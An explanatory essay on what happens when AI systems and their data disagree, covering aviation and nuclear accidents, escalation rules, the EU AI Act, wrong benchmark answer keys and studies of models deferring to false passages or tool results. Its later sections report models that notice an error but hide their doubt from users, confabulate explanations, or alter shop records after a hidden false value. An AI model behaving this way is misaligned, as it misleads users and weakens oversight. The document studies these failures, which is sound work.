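On 1 June 2009, the computers of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris detected that its airspeed readings disagreed and handed control to the crew. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, according to BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the official French investigation. As Flight Safety Foundation recounts, the flight control system rejected the data, switched off the autopilot and automatic thrust, and changed to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres.

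The captain was resting, and the two copilots were taken by surprise. The one flying pulled the nose up sharply. In less than a minute, the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly safely, and it then stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the readings went wrong, killing all 228 people on board. Yet the ice had not made any display show a false speed for more than about a minute.

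Several computer systems had identified the origin of the problem, but each reported only how the problem affected that system, and no displayed message clearly indicated that the airspeeds disagreed. The copilots noticed that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for that situation.

A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. BEA suggests several possible reasons, including little exposure to stalls in training and brief earlier warnings that could have seemed false. The warning also depended partly on the suspect airspeed readings. It used the angle of attack, which the computers treated as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning could stop while the aircraft was still deep in a stall.

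The pilots had no direct display of the angle of attack. BEA asked the European and American regulators to consider requiring one, and asked the European regulator to study a dedicated warning for faults like this. An angle-of-attack sensor can also be wrong, as on the 737 MAX, but its reading would not have come from the blocked probes.

Even so, the crew had some information that did not depend on the probes. The procedure for lost airspeed relied on setting a suitable nose angle and engine thrust, and the pilots could see both. But neither copilot had practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. Li and colleagues refer to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation, which is that automation gives operators less practice and leaves them with the hardest cases.

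Handing control to a person does not necessarily transfer legal responsibility. In May 2026, a French appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had blamed poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults. A lower court had cleared both companies in 2023, and both said they would appeal the conviction.

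### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to reduce the pressure in one of the reactors and then stuck open. The valve's indicator light in the control room went out even so, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor core melted.

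The President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close, not whether it had closed. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. A shop makes the same mistake if its screen shows an order as cancelled as soon as the assistant sends the request.

A thermometer on the pipe below the valve gave a better clue. It read high, as expected with the valve open. But the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to high readings and did not take this one as a sign that the valve was stuck open. They also lacked specific training in the danger that followed, when the cooling water in the core reached its boiling point.

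Both accidents suggest that a person who has to settle a disagreement needs information that doesn't come from the suspect source. At Three Mile Island, this could have been a sensor that detected the valve's actual position. For the tank, it could be a glass tube on the side that shows the water level. A second screen displaying the same gauge would not help. The thermometer and the A330's instruments show that independent information isn't enough, because people also have to trust it and know how to use it.

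### Too many alarms and too much trust

People stop responding to alarms that are usually false. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and nothing separated the important ones from the rest. Even a well-designed check can produce too many alarms. A site that checks 100 gauges once a minute, at the earlier alarm threshold of three standard deviations, would have a false alarm about every four minutes. If one gauge a week fails and sets off an alarm, only about one alarm in 2,700 is real.

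Requiring three large residuals in a row would cut the false alarms at that site to about one a year, if the random errors are independent from one minute to the next. A big fault would take two minutes longer to raise an alarm. But any three consecutive checks would have only a one in eight chance of catching an offset of three standard deviations, so the site would need another test, such as a cumulative sum, for smaller faults.

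The opposite problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence against it. The A330's flight director, a pair of bars that guides the pilot's steering, disappeared and came back several times. BEA thinks the flight director may have led the crew to believe their actions were right. In an experiment that Gaube and others published in 2021, doctors reading chest X-rays made less accurate diagnoses when they received wrong advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert.

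Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, cite further studies in which people overseeing AI missed its errors or failed to intervene effectively, and some in which they introduced errors and biases of their own. They warn that oversight can create an illusion of control if it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. An employee with ten seconds per case and no access to the original records is in that position.

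The workload makes this worse. In the earlier example with the strong model, 10,000 checks produced 680 disagreements. At three minutes each, they would take a reviewer 34 hours. If the shop allows only eight hours, the reviewer has about 42 seconds for each, which is enough time to click "approve" but not to look for a parcel.

### A workable escalation rule

An escalation rule sets when a case goes to a person and what happens next. The table gives possible rules for the shop and the tank.

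| | Disputed refund | Disputed water level |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The assistant and the database disagree about whether a parcel came back, and a mistake would cost more than £28 | The gauge and the AI's estimate differ by more than 5 units in three checks in a row |
| Meanwhile | The shop holds the money and tells the customer why | The valve lets in as much water as flows out |
| The AI's claim | "Returned", from a courier's message on Tuesday | 240, from the flow meters; last corrected six hours ago |
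| The source's claim | "Not returned", from the warehouse scanner on Monday | 200, from the gauge one minute ago; last calibrated in March |
| Independent check | Look for the parcel on the returns shelf | Read the glass tube on the tank |
| If nobody answers | After a day, the case goes to a second person; the money stays on hold | After four hours, the system calls a second technician; after eight, it lets in slightly less water than flows out |
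| Afterwards | Correct the entry and find out why the scanner missed the parcel | Repair the gauge and mark its readings since the fault began as unreliable |

The ages and origins of the two claims often explain the conflict. In the refund case, the database may not have recorded Tuesday's delivery yet. It also helps if the person does the independent check before seeing either claim. A technician who knows that the AI's estimate is 240 may accept a reading of 235 on the glass as close enough.

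Silence should never count as approval, because an overloaded reviewer would then approve everything without looking. The default has to be whatever does least harm if the wait is long. For the tank, this means moving away from the nearer limit. The default also has to be an action the system can carry out without the disputed reading.

The last row of the table makes escalation improve the system over time. Whoever settles a case should record whether the AI, the source or both were wrong. If the gauge was at fault in eight of the last ten cases, the operator should repair it rather than keep sending technicians to the tank. But nobody should change the source just because the AI disagreed with it. The correction should rest on the independent check, or the AI's mistakes will end up in the record that people use to check the AI.

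Since shared errors cause no disagreement, some checks also have to happen on a schedule. Li and colleagues give a formula for how far apart these checks can be. If each step of a task is right with probability *p*, given that the earlier steps were right, then *L* steps are all right with probability *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. This stays at or above a target *t* if the checks are at most ln *t* ÷ ln *p* steps apart, rounded down. With *p* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.5, that is 13 steps. The formula sets only the spacing, and each check still needs outside evidence, such as a look at the shelf.

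### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers most parts of this arrangement, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, so the rules could apply to a tank controller at a waterworks. They would not normally apply to a shop's assistant. Four of its articles are relevant:

- **Article 10, data governance.** Providers must manage the data they use for training, validation and testing, including its origin, preparation and gaps. The data must be as free of errors and as complete as possible for the system's purpose. This covers the answer key of a test, but not a gauge that jams once the system is in use.
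- **Article 12, logging.** The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. Only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, does the article specifically require a record of the reference database used for the check.
- **Article 14, human oversight.** The people in charge must be able to notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override the output, and stop the system in a safe state. As Li and colleagues note, the measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.
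- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both in itself and in its surroundings. The article mentions redundancy and backup plans as ways to achieve this, and also requires suitable measures against data poisoning.

None of the four articles settles whether the model or the source should prevail when they disagree. Article 14 also doesn't explicitly require the overseer to have information independent of the disputed source, although a provider could hardly show that oversight was effective if the overseer had no better information than the operators at Three Mile Island.

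As of December 2026, these obligations do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay is partly meant to give companies access to the technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply.

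## When a model and its answer key disagree, which is wrong?

The four views differ partly over the factual question of how often the source is wrong when it disagrees with a model. Answer keys give the best evidence on this because an expert can rework an exam question to check the stored answer, whereas nobody can now measure last month's water level.

In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A program flagged items whose labels a trained model confidently contradicted. Paid online workers then rechecked those items and found that about half were mislabeled, which gave an estimated average error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets. The figure is a minimum because the workers checked only flagged items.

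Today's models are much stronger, and they are more often right when they disagree with an answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of its questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong key, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61. So when strong models agree on a different answer from the key on a test of this kind, the key is wrong about nine times in ten. The proportion is lower for harder questions, where the models make more mistakes.

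### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented dispute concerns *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test designed to be too hard for AI, with 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI ran the project. Contributors first submitted each question to several leading models, and a question with a short exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. Human reviewers then examined the questions that went forward, but they did not have to verify a contributor's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

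FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors when it tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), by Andrew White of FutureHouse, describes how it checked them. An agent searched for published evidence on the text-only questions, and human experts assessed a sample of 150. Published research contradicted 29% of the answers, with a stated margin of 3.7 points, and supported 51%. Another 19% depended on assumptions or opinion.

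One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The key gave oganesson, so a model that answered "radon" would have been marked wrong. But physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each of which lasted less than a thousandth of a second, and they predict it would be a solid at room temperature.

Phan and colleagues later carried out audits of their own. Experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of 300 questions overall, and on 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Three things could explain why this is lower than FutureHouse's 29%:

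- **How many experts have to object.** Phan and colleagues calculated that their figure would be 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count a question as wrong.
- **What the experts look for.** FutureHouse searched for published research that contradicted the answer. An expert who relies on general knowledge may accept an answer that a specialist paper contradicts.
- **Chance.** For a sample of 150, a margin of 3.7 points is one standard error, so the 95% range runs from roughly 22% to 37%. That range includes 25% but not 18%.

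The number of objections required to mark an answer key wrong seems to matter most. If three experts review a question whose key is right, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, at least one will do so 14% of the time, but two or more will do so less than 1% of the time. Requiring only one objection therefore marks many sound questions as wrong. Requiring a majority can miss real errors, because on a narrow topic the one dissenter may be the only reviewer who knows the subject. The true error rate in these fields is probably between 18% and 29%, which is high even at the lower end.

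### A full revision of the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the contributor's reasoning, while several models made eight attempts at it. In-house experts then weighed the evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams each proposed a correction, and models sometimes suggested others. In-house experts chose from or combined these proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to decide.

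More than 668 keys were right. Many revisions changed only the contributor's reasoning, which graders don't use, and about half of the questions that failed the first stage had valid answers.

Some of the errors were clear. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most of the eye muscles, and the key placed the damage in the wrong part of the brainstem. Others depended on how one reads the question. In speculative decoding, one language model drafts words and a second accepts or rejects them. A question asked what share of the drafts the second model would accept if the two models were identical. The key gave slightly less than 1, because chips round numbers differently in the two roles. The revisers changed this to exactly 1, which is right in theory, although an engineer who has measured the rate could defend the original answer.

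The next table shows the percentage of text-only questions each model got right. The first two columns cover only the ones whose wording or answer the revisers changed.

| Model | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Whole test, before | Whole test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 39.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 33.4 | 43.3 |
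| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 48.2 | 30.0 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.2 | 48.5 | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.9 | 47.5 | 24.9 | 36.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8.3 | 43.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 |

Scores rose by 30 to 40 points on the changed questions and by 8 to 12 points on the whole test. For most models, the gain on the whole test was about a quarter of the gain on the changed questions, which implies that the revisers changed the wording or the answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions. The ranking on the whole test stayed the same apart from a tie, so the errors distorted the scores much more than the order. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

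Correcting an answer key doesn't show that the model was right. Even after the revision, every model failed about half of the changed questions. Most of these failures may well be the models' own errors, so the original key and the model were often both wrong on the same question.

### Whether confidence reveals a wrong key

Test makers could use models' confidence to decide which questions to recheck if models were less confident on faulty ones. Zhai and colleagues compared each model's stated confidence on questions with faulty wording before and after repair. Confidence rose by between 2 and 11 points on these questions, depending on the model, but hardly changed on the test as a whole. Lower confidence can therefore help identify questions that are ambiguous or lack information, though for some models the difference is small.

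This result doesn't apply to a wrong key, despite the paper's claim that confidence is strongly associated with errors in either the question or the answer. A model taking a test doesn't see the key. If only the stored answer is wrong, the model reads the same text before and after the correction, so its confidence shouldn't change.

High confidence in an answer marked wrong is a more promising sign of a wrong key. Before the revision, the models were often marked wrong on the changed questions despite being very confident. After the revision, the measured gap between GPT-5.2's confidence and its accuracy on those questions fell from 63 to 28 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the gap remained because models are also confident in many of their own mistakes. A confident answer that contradicts the key is a good reason to have an expert check the key, but not enough reason to change it.

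### How discarding easy questions concentrates errors

The way the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam selected questions would have produced its high error rate even if contributors had been careful. Suppose 3 of 100 draft questions have wrong keys, models answer 90% of the other 97 correctly, and the organisers discard every question on which the models match the key. On average, 9.7 of the 97 sound questions remain. All 3 faulty questions remain, because neither the correct answer nor a different wrong answer matches the key. They make up 3 ÷ 12.7, or 24%, of the finished test.

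In general, if a fraction *e* of the draft keys are wrong and models answer a fraction *a* of the sound questions correctly, the wrong share of the finished test is

*e* ÷ (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

The table applies this to the same drafts with weaker and stronger models.

| Sound questions the models answer correctly | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Share of the finished test that is wrong |
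|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5 | 3 | 6% |
| 80% | 19.4 | 3 | 13% |
| 90% | 9.7 | 3 | 24% |
| 95% | 4.9 | 3 | 38% |
| 99% | 1.0 | 3 | 76% |

As models improve, test makers who use this method need more accurate drafts to keep the same error rate. The formula slightly overstates the problem, because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the key, and the organisers then discard that faulty question too.

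The figures for Humanity's Last Exam fit this account. Contributors submitted more than 70,000 drafts, and the roughly 13,000 that the models got wrong went on to human reviewers. If all the faulty questions were among those 13,000, this filter multiplied the error rate by about 5.4, so an error rate of 15.4% in the finished test would correspond to only about 3% of the drafts. The real rate among the drafts was probably higher, because reviewers must have removed some faulty questions afterwards.

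The scores on the revised exam also fit the idea that many of the changed questions were never especially hard and had survived the filter only because their answer keys were wrong. Every model did better on the corrected questions than on the whole exam. GPT-5.2, for example, got 52.5% of them right, compared with 43.3% overall. Another possible explanation is that models helped check and repair the questions, so some corrections may have moved the key towards an answer that models tend to give, whether or not it is right.

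### HLE-Diamond

The organisers have since issued a smaller, cleaned version called HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reports in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that this version has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI refined them with help from research communities, according to the same document. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond for a tenth of its overall intelligence score.

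HLE-Diamond's results aren't comparable with those from the original exam, because Artificial Analysis used 2,158 text-only questions for that exam, while HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, including 272 with images. The company scores models on all 1,000 even if they can't read images. The benchmark's description gives no estimate of how many answer keys are still wrong, so a score of 90% could mean that a model gets a tenth of the questions wrong, or that it has almost reached the limit set by errors in the keys. Another language model checks each answer against the key, and it can make mistakes even when the key is right.

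### Tests that reject working programs

In programming tests, the answer key is usually a set of automatic checks that run the model's code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks taken from real open-source projects, such as fixing a reported bug. In 2024, OpenAI hired software developers to screen the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

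Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the checks required a particular way of writing the solution, such as a function name the task never mentioned, and so rejected working code. In 18.8%, they tested for features the task had not asked for. The other 5.1% had different problems. Across the 138 tasks, the checks were at fault more often than the model was, even though experienced developers had already approved every task.

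The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 kept failing them. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. Errors were concentrated in the same way in Humanity's Last Exam, but here the concentration arose when the auditors chose which tasks to review. The true share could be higher than 16%, because the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably may also have faulty checks, especially lenient ones that pass code that does not work.

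### Correcting the key only where models object

Reviewing only the disagreements finds many errors for each hour of an expert's time, but it corrects only the answer-key errors that lower the model's score and leaves those that raise it.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. Models A and B each answer 900 questions correctly. On those 50, A gives the right answer to 30 and the key's wrong answer to the other 20. B gives the right answer to 45, including 25 of the 30 that A gets right, and gives wrong answers that differ from the key's on the remaining 5. The table shows their marks.

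| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 900 |
| Marks with the original key | 890 | 855 |
| Marks after experts review only A's disagreements | 920 | 880 |
| Marks after experts review every question | 900 | 900 |

The original key underrated A by 10 marks, but the partly corrected key overrates it by 20. The correction helps B too, but B still loses marks on the 20 questions where A and the key share a mistake. The two models are equally good, yet their scores are now 40 marks apart, a larger gap than before the correction. If developers also use the partly corrected key for training, A will still be rewarded for those 20 mistakes.

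Using several models to find suspicious questions helps, because B would have objected to all 20. It helps less if the models make the same mistakes, which the earlier comparison of more than 350 language models found they tend to do. In the MMLU study, all 12 models came from three companies, so all of them could easily miss an error in the key that matches a common belief on the internet.

Some errors only favour the model. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes. This alone could overstate an agent's performance by 38%. A reviewer who looked only at failures would have missed this error because the agents had passed.

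Zhai and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having experts judge every question, and they did not treat agreement among models as proof that a key was right. But the experts could be prompted to recheck a question when several strong models all failed it, and not when all of them succeeded, so the rechecks went mainly to keys that conflicted with the models' answers.

### What would settle it

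To find out which side is usually wrong in a given field, experts need to review a random sample of questions, including those where the model and the key agree. They should reach their own answer before seeing the key's or the model's. They also shouldn't know where the two disagree, or they may look harder for faults in the key's answers to those questions.

In a similar check, Epoch AI, a research organisation, had mathematicians review for a second time a random selection of problems from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that it introduced in 2024 and later revised. About one in 20 needed a correction. Because the selection was random, that figure applies to the whole set, unlike OpenAI's 59.4%.

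If experts check a purely random sample, they spend most of their time on agreements, where errors are rare. It is more efficient to sample agreements and disagreements separately and then weight the results. Suppose a model agrees with the key on 1,700 of 2,000 questions and disagrees on 300. Experts check 150 of each and find that the key is wrong in 75 of the disagreements and 3 of the agreements. Scaled up, this gives about 150 errors in the key among the disagreements and 34 among the agreements, or 9% of the test. The estimate of 34 is very uncertain because it rests on only 3 errors in 150 checks, and the true number could be anywhere from about 7 to 97. Extra reviewing time would therefore be better spent on agreements, although each hour there turns up fewer errors.

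The organisers also have to decide in advance how many experts must reject a key before it counts as wrong, since that choice alone moved one estimate from 18% to 25%. They also need a third category for questions that the experts cannot resolve. In the revised exam, most of the doubtful answers in mathematics and biology were found to be clearly right or clearly wrong, but about two thirds or more of those in physics, engineering and the humanities stayed uncertain. In those fields, a model's disagreement with the key may be impossible to resolve correctly until someone rewrites the question.

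## Do AI systems notice when the data they receive is wrong?

A model can question a source, or stop and call a person, only if it notices that something is wrong, but noticing doesn't guarantee that it will do either. Suppose an AI is filling a tank whose gauge has jammed at 200, while the flow meters imply 240. The AI might never compare the two figures. It might compare them, see that they conflict, and still report 200 without comment. Or it might report the conflict and keep filling the tank as though the gauge were right. Each failure needs a different remedy, but many experiments record only the final answer, so researchers can't tell which failure occurred.

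### False passages in a prompt

The standard experiment gives a language model a question along with a passage that contains a false answer. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) did this with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and place names. They changed the answers in the passages by amounts ranging from slight to absurd. They also asked each question without a passage to see whether the model already knew the answer. The table shows how often six models of the time gave the passage's answer.

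| Model | Passage wrong, model's own answer right | Passage right, model's own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |

The study's best-known finding is that models override their own correct answers more than 60% of the time, but only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 did so that often. The last column also matters, because a model that ignored every passage would never adopt a false answer but would be useless for looking things up. A model can resist false passages without also resisting true ones. Claude Opus adopted about half as many false answers as GPT-4o and accepted correct ones just as often.

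The models were less likely to adopt a passage's answer when it was far from their own. Without a passage, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of one drug. It changed its answer when the passage gave 30 or 45 mg, but not when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. The correct dose was 30 mg, so GPT-4o rejected the most extreme errors but accepted one that was 50% too high. Confidence also had a small effect. For every additional 10 percentage points of probability that a model gave its own answer, it followed the passage 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

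How well the false passage is written also matters. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which models stuck to what they had learned in training. Later work traced this to clumsy edits, and showed that models readily defer to false text that is coherent and convincing.

A passage can keep a model from using what it knows, even when the passage doesn't contradict that knowledge. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, first confirmed that a model knew a fact, then asked a question that required this fact and a new one from a passage. Llama 3.1 70B answered "unknown" to 24% of the biology questions without the passage and 63% with it. Telling the model that the passage was insufficient and that it should use its own knowledge brought the figure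 back to 24%. But when the passage contained both facts, the model almost never answered "unknown".

None of this shows whether the models noticed the false answers, but reasoning models made it possible to check because they write out their working before answering. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 false passages for 100 questions, and it repeated the false answer in 78 cases. One passage claimed that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo. In its working, DeepSeek-R1 put Oslo at about 60 degrees north and the Arctic Circle above 66, and suggested that the passage might contain an error. It then wrote "I have to go with what's written there" and answered "Oslo".

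Deferring to the document may have been reasonable, since people who supply a document often want its answer. But the final answer was just "Oslo", so a user who read only that would not have learned of the doubt.

Marjanović and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 explained errors away. They gave it short texts labelled as positive or negative, without saying what the labels meant, and asked it to label another. When three quarters of the labels were wrong, its reasoning grew to about six times the usual length. In one case it settled on the theory that a text was positive if it had an even number of e's.

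Models in 2026 still tend to defer to documents that contradict them. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that, on all but one data set, models adopted the conflicting document's answer in most cases. GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open-weight models. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses mentioned it. Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the model's own answer, so users were warned less often when the model had adopted the document's answer. Models were misled most on the psychology questions, where they also gave the fewest warnings.

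### Wrong values from tools

An agent has more chances to notice an error, because it works over many steps and can look things up again. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. In four fifths of the 1,920 trials, a program was set to interfere with one tool result. For three of the four types of fault, the agent received an error message because the tool timed out, had disappeared, or rejected a parameter as if it had been renamed. The fourth type was a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

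Another language model, which was not told which trials contained faults, judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row shows that the 58.8% overstates how often agents spotted the wrong value. If they would have complained about something else in 26.8% of those trials anyway, the wrong value prompted a complaint in only about 44% of the remaining trials. An agent can notice an error just by reading the error message, but to notice a wrong value it has to compare the value with something else, such as a fuel reading with the size of the tank.

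False alarms would also be a burden. If one tool result in 100 were wrong, and agents complained at the rates in the table, 10,000 results would lead to about 59 justified complaints and 2,650 unjustified ones. A person who investigated every complaint would find a real error in about one of every 46.

Three of the six models were reasoning models, each paired with an ordinary model from the same family. When there was a fault, the reasoning models treated it as a problem 9.3 points less often than the ordinary models. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but this did not help them reach the right result. The gap in noticing was 16.6 points for the Qwen pair but only 4.0 points for the DeepSeek pair, a difference small enough that it could be chance. Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, so some of the gap may come from reasoning models saying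 less.

In a further test, Kraishan told the agents to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. The share of wrong values they treated as problems went from 60.6% to 59.6%. This test covered only the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5.

The other models were DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen3, so the experiment did not include the strongest models available in 2026. It also used only 24 tasks, so the true figure for these models could be anywhere from about 46% to 71%, compared with the measured 58.8%. The experiment is better evidence of the gap between error messages and wrong values than of the exact rates.

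A wrong value can also change what an agent does next. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a small open model, Qwen3-8B, was to take each possible next step after an order lookup in a simulated shop either failed with an error message or returned a false order status. The failed lookup changed the model's most likely step at 28 points, and at 16 of them the new step was to look something up again. The false status changed it at 15 points. The new step was never a lookup, and in 9 cases it was an action that altered the shop's records. So an obvious fault tended to make the model more careful, while a hidden one could lead it to make a change that might be hard to undo. The result comes from one small model, and Xu and colleagues did not let it carry out its most likely steps.

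### Errors in an agent's own notes

Agents keep notes on long tasks because the full history becomes too long to use well. In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes down its plan and the facts it has verified, and can then clear the rest of the conversation. The trained version read about an eighth as much text as a standard agent and got more than twice as many answers right. But the notes become another data source that can be wrong.

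To test this, Zhu and colleagues altered the notes by hand at different points in runs that had otherwise succeeded:

- **Just after planning.** The agent followed the altered plan to the end, because it had not yet gathered any evidence that could contradict it.
- **In the middle of a run.** The agent often caught an altered fact, because the search results that had established the fact were still in the conversation.
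- **After clearing the conversation.** The agent never recovered, because the evidence was gone.

The test shows a pattern but gives no rates, because cases were not counted. The pattern fits the tank example, where the model was reset to the gauge's reading every hour and so had nothing to compare the gauge with.

Keeping the whole history doesn't solve the problem either. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a standard agent with no notes picked the wrong company on its fifth step, then spent more than thirty steps looking for a song that didn't exist. It still had all its earlier results, but it never rechecked its choice of company. Zhu and colleagues suggest attaching a pointer to the evidence for each noted fact, so the agent can fetch that evidence again after clearing the conversation. They have not yet tested this.

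### Improving detection

Telling a model to be careful is easy but unreliable. Kraishan's instruction to check each result had no effect, and *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* reports that prompting small models to abstain fails when the passage is misleading.

Kraishan recommends checking values when they reach the agent, instead of watching only for error messages. An ordinary program can do much of this, although it catches only the errors that somebody anticipated. For example, it can reject a kettle capacity of 17 litres, or look up an order again if its status has changed since the last step.

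A separate model call that only checks the data might catch other errors that an agent misses while working on a task. Kraishan describes a 2024 study in which a short warning helped models spot a faulty tool's errors. Those models only had to accept or reject a single result, whereas Kraishan's agents were in the middle of a task. However, a separate call would add cost to every lookup and raise false alarms of its own.

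Wu and colleagues used the model's own probabilities to compare its confidence in its answers with and without the passage. Their program adjusted for the fact that passages usually raise confidence, then kept the more confident answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but when the passage was right, it kept its own wrong answers about four times as often as before. ClashEval contains far more false passages than a normal document collection, so the method could lower overall accuracy where nearly all the passages are correct.

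### Noticing an error and staying silent

Better detection helps only if the model reports what it finds. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, measured how placing a false claim within an ordinary task affects whether models correct it. They wrote 300 requests that each contained a false claim, such as a request to summarise the speech in which Einstein accepted the Nobel Prize for relativity. (He won it mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect.) Each model received the request alone, and then as part of a task with background, a required format and an instruction discouraging unrequested comments. The last column shows how often a model that had corrected a claim in the plain request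 went along with it in the task.

| Model | Corrected in the plain request | Corrected within a task | Corrections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
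| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

A model's score on the plain requests is a poor predictor of what it will do when given a task. GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B both corrected 96.3% of the claims in plain requests, but GPT-5.1 lost nearly twice as many of its corrections in the tasks. Some of the corrections were lost because the models obeyed a task that discouraged comments. Chen and colleagues also tried up to ten versions of each task and typically needed between one and four to make a model comply, so the losses from a single request may be smaller.

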